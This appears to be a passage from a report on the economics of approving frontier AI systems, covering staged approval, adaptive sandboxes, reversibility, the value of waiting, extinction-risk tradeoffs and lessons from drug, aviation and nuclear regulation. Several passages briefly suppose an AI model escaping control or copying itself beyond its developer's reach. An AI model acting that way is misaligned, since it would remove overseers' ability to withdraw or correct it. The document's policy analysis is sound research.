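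By March 2025, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had reached the two-stage result, which the 2026 version keeps. The later versions change the assumptions of the 2023 version but do not show that its argument was wrong. They start with a system that has already been designed, so the developer no longer chooses how novel to make it, a choice that approval could not correct. They also let people privately disagree about the danger, which undermines liability. In the 2023 version everybody had the same beliefs, so a developer liable for the harm would correctly estimate what it would owe.

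A real regulator probably faces both problems, and neither version covers the two together. Two-stage approval would control what developers release, but a developer could still choose a dangerous line of research. Liability would discourage that choice only to the extent that the developer believed in the danger and could pay for the harm. This gives some support to requiring approval before training, when a developer can still change what it plans to build.

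Testing plus liability is also more fragile than the two-stage policy. It depends on the trial to reveal large harms before they happen, because the developer could not pay for them afterwards. If the trial misses the danger, the developer decides much as it would have without a trial.

### When nothing going wrong is misleading

So far we have assumed that the trial produces one result that everybody sees. But a developer usually learns more than the regulator, who may not know what the developer has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that the regulator often cannot know in advance what the industry will learn, how fast, or whether learning is possible at all.

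*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models the regulation of a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. The developer expands the technology in irreversible steps. It is more willing to take risks than the regulator, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm. Both learn about the technology as it expands, and the developer always knows at least as much as the regulator. To protect herself, the regulator judges each policy by the worst outcome it could produce across all the ways the developer might learn.

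An adaptive sandbox is the policy with the best guarantee. The developer can expand up to a limit without paying extra tax and may not go beyond it. The regulator sets the limit where she would stop if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. She raises or lowers it as her beliefs change, regardless of what the developer believes.

If the developer stops before reaching the limit, it must have learned something discouraging. The developer is more reckless than the regulator, so she would also have wanted to stop had she known the same thing. Below the limit, its private knowledge can therefore only help her. At the limit, the developer may want to continue because it has good reason to think the technology safe, or because it is slightly more hopeful than before and happy to gamble. The regulator cannot tell which, so she holds it there. Whether the developer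 stops early or reaches the limit, she does at least as well as she would have done alone.

This limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. If a harmful technology tends to reveal itself through sudden bad news, each period without such news rightly makes the developer a little more confident. But the developer may become confident enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop.

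The following example shows how this could happen. There is a 2% chance that a system is dangerous, and the developer can expand its use in three stages. If the system is safe, each stage adds a benefit of 1. If it is dangerous, the stages do harm of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the developer bears a tenth of each. Each stage has an even chance of exposing a dangerous system, too late to prevent that stage's harm but in time to stop the next. After one quiet stage, the chance that the system is dangerous is

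(0.02 × 0.5)/(0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 1.01%.

| Stage | Harm if dangerous | Chance of danger if all has been quiet | Highest chance the regulator accepts | Highest chance the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.01% | 0.99% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.51% | 0.10% | 0.99% |

The regulator would stop after the first stage. The developer continues through all three, because by the last one its estimate has fallen to 0.51%, below the 0.99% it accepts. If it had learned nothing, its estimate would still have been 2% and it would have stopped after the second stage. This small amount of learning from the quiet stages lowers society's expected payoff from −0.24 to −3.26. With a limit after the first stage, the expected payoff is +0.78 whether or not the developer learns.

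Without a firm limit, the worst case can be very bad even if the developer and regulator have similar attitudes to risk. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's calculations, the regulator has a risk aversion of 2 on a standard economic scale. As the technology becomes more powerful, the regulator's worst-case payoff levels off at about −3 if the developer's risk aversion is 1.6, but falls indefinitely if it is 1.4. An ordinary tax on expansion does not prevent this. Subsidies inside the sandbox also do harm, because they give the developer a reason to continue after bad news.

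This result answers part of the question the cheap-talk model left open. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that asking the developer to report its beliefs cannot improve the regulator's guaranteed payoff. The regulator should change the limit only when evidence changes her own beliefs, so a developer that wants to expand has to produce that evidence.

The limit works even if the regulator cannot withdraw approval, since the model assumes that no step can be reversed, and it does not require liability payments. It also gives some protection against harms that trials cannot reveal, because a regulator who learns nothing leaves the limit in place. She may then keep a safe technology small forever, which is a wrongful refusal. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish technologies such as medicines, where trials reliably produce information, from opaque ones, and think that AI is often opaque. For opaque technologies,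 they suggest that regulators invest in gathering information themselves.

The limit cannot make the first step safe. The regulator chooses it by weighing benefits and harms at her starting estimate of the danger, which the developer is assumed to share. If her evidence is compatible with any estimate from 0.01% to 10%, the model does not determine which one she should start from. And if a dangerous system could escape even at the smallest available scale, a regulator who started from the pessimistic end of that range might have to set the limit at zero.

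### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

Most regulators can use more than one of these instruments. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) ask which combination is best when a firm pays for its own tests and decides when to stop testing.

The model has a testing phase and a market phase. Information arrives gradually in both, and everyone uses it to update a shared estimate of the chance that the product is good. The firm gives up testing if the estimate falls below one threshold, the product goes on sale if it rises above a second, and the product comes off the market if it later falls below a third. An unregulated firm would skip the tests, start selling immediately and never stop.

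| Instrument | What the regulator decides | What the firm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | How much the firm pays while a harmful product is on sale | When to abandon testing, start selling and withdraw |
| Withdrawal | When the product must come off the market | When to abandon testing and start selling |
| Authorization | When sales may start and when they must stop | When to abandon testing |

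Making the firm pay for all the harm works perfectly if the firm also receives all the benefit, but it usually doesn't. Suppose a firm earns 1 a year from a product that brings society 3 a year if it is good and costs society 6 a year if it is bad. Full liability would leave the firm with +1 or −6, and it would give up on too many good products. If it instead paid only 3 a year for a bad product, it would be left with +1 or −2, the same ratio as society's +3 and −6, so it would withdraw the product at the right time. But its stakes would be a third of society's, while its testing costs would stay the same. It would therefore abandon testing too soon and, if the tests went well, start selling too soon.

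If the regulator orders withdrawal at that same point instead of imposing liability, the firm keeps more of its profit and tests for longer. Under authorization, she also controls when sales start, and the firm decides only how long to test. If the benefits to the rest of society are small, the firm tests too much, because it gains from a lucky run of results and is not liable if the product turns out badly. She can correct this by imposing some liability while keeping her standards for approval and withdrawal at their ideal levels. If the wider benefits are large, the firm tests too little, and the best policy is to remove liability and be somewhat lenient about both approval and withdrawal.

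Even if AI's benefits would far exceed its developers' profits, this is not an argument for lenient approval and legal protection where the risk is loss of control. In the model, harm builds up steadily while the product is on sale and ends when the firm withdraws it, so a mistaken approval does damage only until then. Henry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if the harm came all at once, liability would no longer give the firm a reason to withdraw afterwards, because the damage would already have happened. If withdrawal were impossible, the regulator would lose her reason to approve early and learn later.

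The model also assumes that testing is expensive but harmless. Tests of frontier AI can be dangerous, so they may need permission and limits of their own.

Liability has another drawback, which applies regardless of the size of anyone's assets. As Koh and Sanguanmoo point out, a regulator can base payments on a technology's harmfulness only if people use it enough for her to learn whether it is harmful. If the technology is catastrophic, she wants to prevent that use. Liability could still support the approval process, for instance by penalizing a developer that hid a bad test result.

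Hidden results matter because a firm can choose when to stop testing and apply for approval. This choice does little damage in Henry and colleagues' model, since the regulator sees every result as it arrives. Suppose instead that a dangerous AI model passes a certain test one time in five, and that the developer can run the test privately and apply after the first pass. If the runs are independent, the developer has a 67% chance of getting a pass within five attempts. The regulator could repeat the successful test and still not know about the failures. Medicine has rules on reporting clinical trials and publishing analysis plans in advance, and Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest such measures to narrow the gap between what firms and regulators know. An AI regulator would need something similar, such as a requirement that developers register tests before running them.

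### The price of changing one's mind

Many decisions fall between freely reversible and irreversible because a regulator can reverse them, but at a cost. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies that cost. Its main example is company mergers, which become difficult to break up once the businesses have combined, but it also applies the argument to drugs and genetically modified organisms.

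A regulator can block an activity at the start, or allow it for one period, learn its true effect and then decide whether to undo it. Suppose the activity has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 1 per period and a 20% chance of doing harm of 6. Its expected value per period is −0.4, so a one-shot rule would block it. But if the later period is worth five times as much as the first, and undoing the activity costs k, the expected value of allowing it and then reviewing it is

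−0.4 + (0.8 × 5) − 0.2k = 3.6 − 0.2k.

The regulator should allow this apparently bad activity if undoing it costs less than 18, and block it if undoing it costs more. If the cost exceeded 30, she would leave the activity in place even if it proved harmful, because stopping it would cost more than the future harm it would do. When the effects are more uncertain, she gains more from waiting to learn about them, provided that reversal still costs little.

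This helps explain why uncertainty about AI can lead sensible people to opposite policies. Someone who thinks a company can easily switch off a bad model will see uncertainty as a reason to release it and learn. If the model might copy itself beyond the company's reach, k is effectively infinite and the expected value in the example falls to −2.4. The formal model also assumes that one period of use reveals the truth. If the danger stayed hidden for longer, the regulator would have taken the first period's risk and learned nothing from it.

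The power to reverse a decision can also deter good projects. A firm may not invest if it expects the regulator to stop the activity later and leave it with the cost of undoing it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that this can deter an activity with positive expected value for society, but only if society gains more from it than the firm does. The regulator could compensate the firm for a reversal. If she cannot, she may do better to promise leniency, or even not to review the decision at all. Such a promise would be hard to justify for a system that might turn out to be catastrophic, so compensation looks like the better option for such systems.

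A firm can also deliberately make its activity hard to undo, and if the regulator cannot commit herself in advance, the firm will make it harder to undo than is good for society. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which began to integrate its platform with WhatsApp's after regulators had approved the takeover, making a later break-up harder. An AI developer could do the same by building a model into hospitals, banks and government offices during a trial, so that switching it off would disrupt all of them. It could even publish the model's weights, after which nobody could withdraw it. To keep the option of withdrawal, a regulator would therefore have to attach conditions to the trial itself, such as a ban on publishing the weights and a requirement that every user keep a working alternative.

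## Theory: how much caution irreversible harm justifies

A regulator who cannot undo an approval can still postpone it. While she waits, the public goes without a system that is probably beneficial, so waiting is worthwhile only if she learns enough to change her decision.

### When waiting beats both approval and refusal

Suppose approval is irreversible, and a system brings a benefit of 1 if it is safe and does harm of 1,000 if it is dangerous. A year's delay would lose 10% of the benefit, but research during that year would show for certain whether the system is dangerous. The regulator would then approve it only if it is safe.

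| Chance that the system is dangerous | Value of approving now | Value of waiting a year | Value of refusing for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | +0.95 | +0.90 | 0 |
| 0.05% | +0.50 | +0.90 | 0 |
| 0.2% | −1.00 | +0.90 | 0 |

The one-shot rule compares only approval and refusal, and its limit here is 0.1%. At 0.05% it recommends approval, although waiting is worth almost twice as much. At 0.2% it recommends refusal, although waiting would very probably deliver a safe system a year late. If c is the share of the benefit that delay destroys, approving now beats waiting only when

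p < cB/(cB + H).

This is the one-shot limit with cB in place of B, or about 0.01%. If the regulator approves now, she gains only the year she would lose by waiting, but she takes the whole risk.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, traces the argument for delaying irreversible decisions to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on developing wilderness. A government that leaves the land alone can still build on it later, whereas building now gives up the chance to decide with better information. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value. This does not mean that more uncertainty always justifies more caution. Kaivanto reports that when Christian Gollier and colleagues studied harms that accumulate over time, they needed extra assumptions, either about people's attitudes to risk or about the possible risks, to conclude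 that it does.

Real research might miss the danger. Suppose the regulator waits, then approves the system if the research has found nothing. At a 0.05% chance of danger, waiting beats approving now only if the research would catch a dangerous system at least 20% of the time. At 0.2%, waiting beats refusal only if the research would catch one at least 55% of the time. The more likely she thinks danger is, the better the research has to be for waiting to beat refusal.

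A pause in AI development is worthwhile only if people learn something during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates the value of a month's pause by taking the later hazard that the month's learning removes and subtracting the hazard the world still faces during the pause. With the paper's starting values, the first month removes about 0.119 of hazard and adds 0.002. Those values are pessimistic, since they include a later hazard of 1.39, equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each additional month is worth less. By the paper's formula, a 12-month pause is worth about 7.5 times as much as the first month, and a 24-month pause only about 10 times as much.

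The harm from waiting can also rise suddenly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer that pauses alone and is overtaken after about 12 months by a rival that started six months behind. The model is fitted to the 12-month figure, so that figure should not be read as a forecast. But if a regulator's delay lets a less careful developer take the lead, the loss may be much greater than a year of benefits.

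### Why adoption should be gradual

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the value of waiting to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η the chance that a sector already using the technology cannot switch back. A sector should switch when

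this year's gain in output > μ × λ × η × (today's value of the losses from being stuck).

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability of one. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore switch to the new technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. If every sector switched at once, many would be unable to switch back if a disaster came.

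In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, η is one half, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. The old technology improves by 2% a year, people discount the future at 4% a year, and a disaster costs a sector between one and five times its output. The shares below come from their formula.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that a disaster is still coming | Sectors that should have switched if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | The same at 3.8% a year |
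|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster-improving technology should start slightly earlier but take almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with a little over 40 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector stuck with a fast-improving technology suffers more damage each year. And when growth is nearly as high as the discount rate, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

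The result depends heavily on the first of these. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage constant and find that faster growth then calls for faster adoption, as it also does in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. They think many of the feared dangers of AI do grow with capability. This seems right up to a point for loss of control, because a more capable system is harder to contain, but human extinction would be equally bad however capable the system that caused it.

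Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until μ has fallen. Such a ban suits a harm such as disinformation better than loss of control, because a model deployed for a harmless use could still escape and do damage anywhere.

### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people learn about the danger by using the technology, which can reverse the advice to delay.

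Gans's model has two periods. In the first, the regulator chooses what share of possible use to allow. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals that share, so forbidding all use means learning nothing. Suppose full use brings 1 per period, does damage of 1,000 per period if AI is harmful, and counts for 90% as much in the second period. Without any learning, she should allow it if the chance of harm is below 0.1%. If she can withdraw it after the first period, the limit rises to about 0.19%, because a risky first period tells her whether to continue. (These figures are worked out from Gans's assumptions, since the limit printed in the draft has a sign error.)

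In Gans's model, if use is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and a pessimistic one bolder. At a 0.08% chance of harm, the regulator should allow about 64% of possible use in the first period, rather than all of it as she would without learning. At 0.11%, she should allow about 45% rather than none. Above about 0.12%, she should allow none. The argument for using AI to learn about it is therefore weak when the harm is both very large and irreversible. It is weaker still if a single escape could cause all the harm, because Gans, like Guerreiro and colleagues, assumes that harm grows in proportion to use.

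The two papers differ on whether people can learn about the harm without widespread use. Gans calls learning without widespread use "lab learning". It works when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the market, but it works badly when the harm depends on how people respond, as with AI in schools or on social media.

Loss of control does not quite fit either assumption. Waiting a year without running a system gives no evidence about whether it would escape. But learning by doing is useful only if the first clear warning comes before the catastrophe. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, where people would usually have time to react.

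On balance, loss of control is a risk that people can learn about mainly through lab research, provided that somebody does the research. Weaker systems already in use can also show early signs of problems in stronger ones. This favours holding back the most capable system while people study it and go on using its predecessors. It also suggests that a regulator who orders a delay should state what she expects to learn from it.

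### Growth against extinction

So far the size of the harm relative to the benefit has been an assumption. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, derives it from the value that people place on their own lives. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by g a year but has a probability δ of causing human extinction each year. It is worth continuing while

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10% a year, a 1% annual risk costs the equivalent of 6% and is worth taking. A 2% risk costs 12%, so society should stop at once.

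As people get richer, v rises, and eventually even the 1% risk is too high. How soon depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If it is 2 or more, welfare has a ceiling that even infinite consumption could not exceed. With an annual risk of 1%, Jones finds:

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth before stopping | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
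|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones calls the 1% and 2% risks "completely made up", and a second version of the model does not depend on them. In that version, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
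|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly justifies more risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. Longer life can justify more risk, because extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does.

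The longer-life result becomes extreme when society hardly discounts the future. If AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate, the extinction risk Jones would accept rises to about 91%, even with γ at 3. This follows from adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. If people live twice as long and births stay the same, twice as many are alive at any time, so taking a 50% risk of extinction to get there breaks even. Jones also counts a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would reject that and accept less risk.

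The limits of 1.9% and 4.9% apply to a decision about AI as a whole, but a regulator usually decides on one system. If γ is 2 and a system brings a fiftieth of AI's total benefit while carrying the full risk of extinction, its limit is about 0.1%, as in the earlier examples.

Jones's model compares using AI with stopping, although Jones acknowledges that waiting until safety research has lowered the risk may be best. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model, and its corrected code finds that some pause is best in certain cases. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), estimates what the safety research might be worth. At the usual American valuation of life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. In most of the cases Jones considers,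 spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is worthwhile, even without counting future generations. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount was far above current spending.

### Deciding without a probability

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, or a limit to compare it with. Suppose the evidence is compatible with two models, one in which the probability of catastrophe is 0.01% and one in which it is 10%. If the benefit of approval is 1 and the harm from a catastrophe is 1,000, the expected value of approval is about +0.9 under the first model and −99 under the second.

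The regulator could give each model a weight and work out the expected value across both. If she gives the pessimistic model a weight of 0.5%, the average probability of catastrophe is 0.06% and she approves; at 1%, it is 0.11% and she refuses. Critics can object that the weights are no easier to justify than the single probability they replace. Defenders can reply that she has to decide anyway, and that the calculation at least identifies the question to argue about, which is whether the pessimistic model deserves a weight above 0.9%. That reply is fair, but it helps little if no evidence could distinguish a weight of 0.5% from one of 1%.

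Maximin requires no weights on the models. The regulator finds the worst expected result of each option across the models and picks the option whose worst result is best. Refusal is worth 0 under both models, and approval's worst expected result is below 0, so she refuses. Under this rule, the most pessimistic model on her list determines the decision, however implausible it is, so anyone who gets a frightening enough model onto the list can block every system. She can address this problem by admitting only models that fit the evidence. A developer then knows that it has to produce verifiable evidence against the 10% model.

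Critics also say that maximin ignores the benefits lost by refusing. Counting them would not change the answer here, because her maximum regret is about 0.9 if she refuses and 99 if she approves. But if refusal could itself lead to a catastrophe, for instance because a less careful rival would release its system instead, maximin no longer automatically favours refusal.

### The precautionary principle

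Many governments already have a rule, the precautionary principle, for serious harms that science cannot yet confirm. It began in environmental law and now extends to public health and dangerous technologies generally, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. That paper applies the principle to AI. The principle has more than twenty definitions, which Kaivanto arranges by strictness.

- **Weak:** A lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted this version in the Rio Declaration of 1992.
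- **Strong:** Whoever proposes the activity has the burden of proof. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists agreed on this version in 1998.
- **Super-strong:** The activity may not go ahead until science shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto points out that, taken literally, this demands more certainty than a criminal conviction.

Critics say the precautionary principle accounts for only one side of the risk. According to Ethics Unwrapped, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suspects that its supporters neglect the benefits regulation prevents because of loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than one enjoys equal gains. In its strictest form, the principle could forbid both approving a medical AI system and withholding it, since patients might die either way. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* reports the related criticism that the principle can paralyse decisions.

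Stirling (2016), a researcher on technology policy at the University of Sussex, replies that such critics often pay little attention to the form precaution actually takes. Their criticism does not apply to the weak version, which allows for costs. But the weak version does little to help a regulator with a close decision, because it does not determine how much protection is cost-effective. The strong version is closer to approval regulation, where the applicant already has the burden of proof. The regulator must still decide how much proof to require, and the value of waiting is a reason to require more when approval is irreversible.

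### Refuse, wait or approve

The precautionary principle has a rival in the innovation principle, which European industry groups have promoted since 2013. Its weak form requires regulators to consider fully how a rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both amount to considering the harm from wrongful approval and wrongful refusal.

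Kaivanto combines them in a scheme with three outcomes. A test gives each system a score, and dangerous systems tend to score higher than safe ones, though with some overlap. The regulator chooses the cut-off that minimizes the expected cost of her errors. It depends on the ratio

(chance of safety × cost of wrongful refusal)/(chance of danger × cost of wrongful approval).

If the ratio is low enough, practically any score leads to refusal, which Kaivanto calls a red light. If it is high enough, practically any score leads to approval, a green light. Ratios in between give an amber light, and the decision-maker waits and monitors because the evidence could still change her decision.

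A better test widens the amber range. Suppose the chance of danger is 0.2% and wrongful approval does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongful refusal, so that before testing, the expected harm of refusing is about half that of approving. If the average scores of safe and dangerous systems differ by only a fifth of the typical random variation, the best cut-off rejects 99.96% of safe systems, which is effectively a red light. If they differ by twice that variation, the best cut-off rejects 26% of safe systems and 91% of dangerous ones, and a system that passes has only a 0.024% chance of being dangerous.

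The scheme also gives one explanation of why people polarize over AI. Those who think the tests are worthless will decide by the cost ratio alone. Some will want to stop AI and others to remove every restriction, even if their estimates of the costs differ only slightly.

Kaivanto sees a sandbox as a way to keep a product in the amber range, because limiting its scale limits the losses from a mistake while the regulator and the firm learn. But he argues that this does not work for general-purpose models. Careless users, criminals and people who combine several tools can use such a model in ways nobody has listed, and anyone who runs a copy locally can take it across borders. The regulator then cannot estimate the losses, as the scheme requires. She could still use a sandbox for a particular application, such as a medical device built on the model.

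This objection is strongest for misuse, where the harm depends on what people do with the model. For loss of control, a complete list of uses matters less than whether the limits on the model hold. Kaivanto accepts that a sandbox for general-purpose models might be possible on a different theoretical basis. The adaptive limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose could provide that basis, because the regulator needs only an overall estimate of the danger to set the limit.

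## What other industries' approval systems show

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors have made approval decisions for decades, so researchers can study their mistakes. None of them has had to judge a product that might resist being withdrawn from use. The closest precedent for a risk to everyone is the first atomic bomb test, which no regulator reviewed.

### Medicines

A company developing a drug for the American market tests it on animals, then registers it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving it to people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a very large dossier, and the FDA decides whether it may sell the drug. Afterwards the agency can demand more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug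 off the market. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the regulator sees the trials at roughly the same time as the company. A company therefore can't easily run a trial five times and submit only the success, although many important trials still go unreported.

Drug trials are too small to detect rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including even one such death. Once 200,000 people have taken the drug, it will have killed about 20 of them.

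Regulators therefore learn much of what they know about a drug's dangers after approving it. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Drugs approved through accelerated pathways were 3.5 times as likely to receive one. Withdrawal is much rarer. *How safe are new drugs?* found that companies or regulators withdrew 22 of the 528 new drugs Canada approved from 1990 to 2009, including 19 for safety reasons.

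Regulators usually correct a mistaken approval by narrowing it. Of the 52 cancer drugs in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 36 later needed safety action, typically about two years after approval, but only two left the market for safety reasons. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* reports that the leukaemia drug Iclusig left the American market in 2013 because of dangerous blood clots, then returned two months later because its benefits still outweighed its risks for a narrow group of patients.

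The harm from delay is less visible, but economists have estimated it. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which made reviews faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs approved under the reform and later withdrawn for safety lost patients at most about 56,000 years, even if all the harm from those drugs is attributed to the reform. By these estimates, the FDA had previously been too slow. But the comparison is possible only because slow approvals and unsafe approvals both left records, and neither was catastrophic.

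The FDA's accelerated approval pathway, which also dates from 1992, resembles the staged policies of economic theory. The agency approves a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, and the company must then confirm that patients benefit. The confirmation stage works poorly. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that nearly half the uses approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. By August 2025 the United States had withdrawn 31 accelerated approvals in cancer. The 23 that rested on trials without a comparison group took five years on average to withdraw, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*.

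*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* followed 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually confirmed, and found that confirmation took longer when the early evidence showed little benefit or raised safety concerns. A company with a weak drug has little reason to hurry, because it can sell the drug in the meantime. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive sandbox, by contrast, a developer without new evidence must stay at its current limit. This suggests a provisional approval for an AI system should lapse unless the developer provides the promised evidence.

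### Where the medical model fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether frontier AI meets the conditions that let drug regulation work. One condition is an identifiable product. A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients who took it. Developers and customers can change an AI model after approval by training it further or connecting it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product and whether evidence about one version applies to the next.

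A drug that a company abandons also does little harm on the shelf, whereas somebody could steal and run an abandoned model.

Regulators must also be able to observe experiments. Hospitals, funding agencies and insurers help reveal who is testing or selling a drug. AI developers can do much more in private, although training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice it. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and regulators follow hundreds of indicators for each large bank every quarter.

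Ambiguity is a deeper problem. Drug regulators know where to look for most dangers, such as liver damage, and have statistical models for them. With AI, there may be dangers that nobody has imagined. Expert supervision doesn't remove this problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of adopting the strictest possible rule merely because somebody can imagine the end of the world.

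Tests of AI models resemble surrogate measures in medicine, such as tumour shrinkage used to predict survival. Medical researchers can check that prediction by waiting to see which patients live, but AI researchers have no cases of loss of control with which to check whether a model's score on a deception test predicts it.

Finally, common international standards matter more for AI than for medicines, because a dangerous model could spread across borders, while a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it. The history of drug regulation is fairly encouraging here, since European countries moved towards the stricter American standards.

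Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the biggest obstacles to approval regulation for frontier AI are enforcement and, probably more important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't regard either as permanent. American drug law developed gradually, beginning in 1906 with a power to remove products already on sale. Review before sale was added in the 1930s, after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, and proof of effectiveness was required from 1962. But they acknowledge that this gradual approach is flawed for the worst risks, because society may not recover from the disaster that prompts reform.

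### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot check every part of a new airliner itself, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid these employees during the development of the 737 MAX. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016.

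Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Late in development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the agency's key certification engineers did not. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

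Boeing also had test results that would have helped. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, when the usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four, and had called the result catastrophic. The FAA could have repeated this test, but it did not know there was a result worth checking. Verifiable evidence is useful only if the regulator knows it exists or can run its own tests.

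The FAA made a further mistake after the first crash. Its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency sent pilots instructions and left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and after China and the European Union had done so. Better information does not help much if a regulator is reluctant to withdraw an approval.

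Flying became extremely safe under a system that had long used delegation, so the MAX is not a strong argument against all delegation. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA a say in which of their employees act on its behalf. An AI regulator would probably depend even more on developers' staff, since few experts work elsewhere. But the FAA could judge Boeing's work against decades of standards and accident investigations, and an AI regulator would have much less to judge developers' work against.

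### Nuclear power

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set numerical safety goals. One is that a nearby resident's risk of dying in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents. The commission also uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

Engineers estimate such rare events with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the faults that could start an accident, trace the failures that could follow, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years, and each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the core overheats with a yearly probability of

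0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or once in 100,000 years. But if a flood or some other shared cause also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the figure rises to about once in 9,000 years, which misses the benchmark. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out main and backup systems together, and three cores melted.

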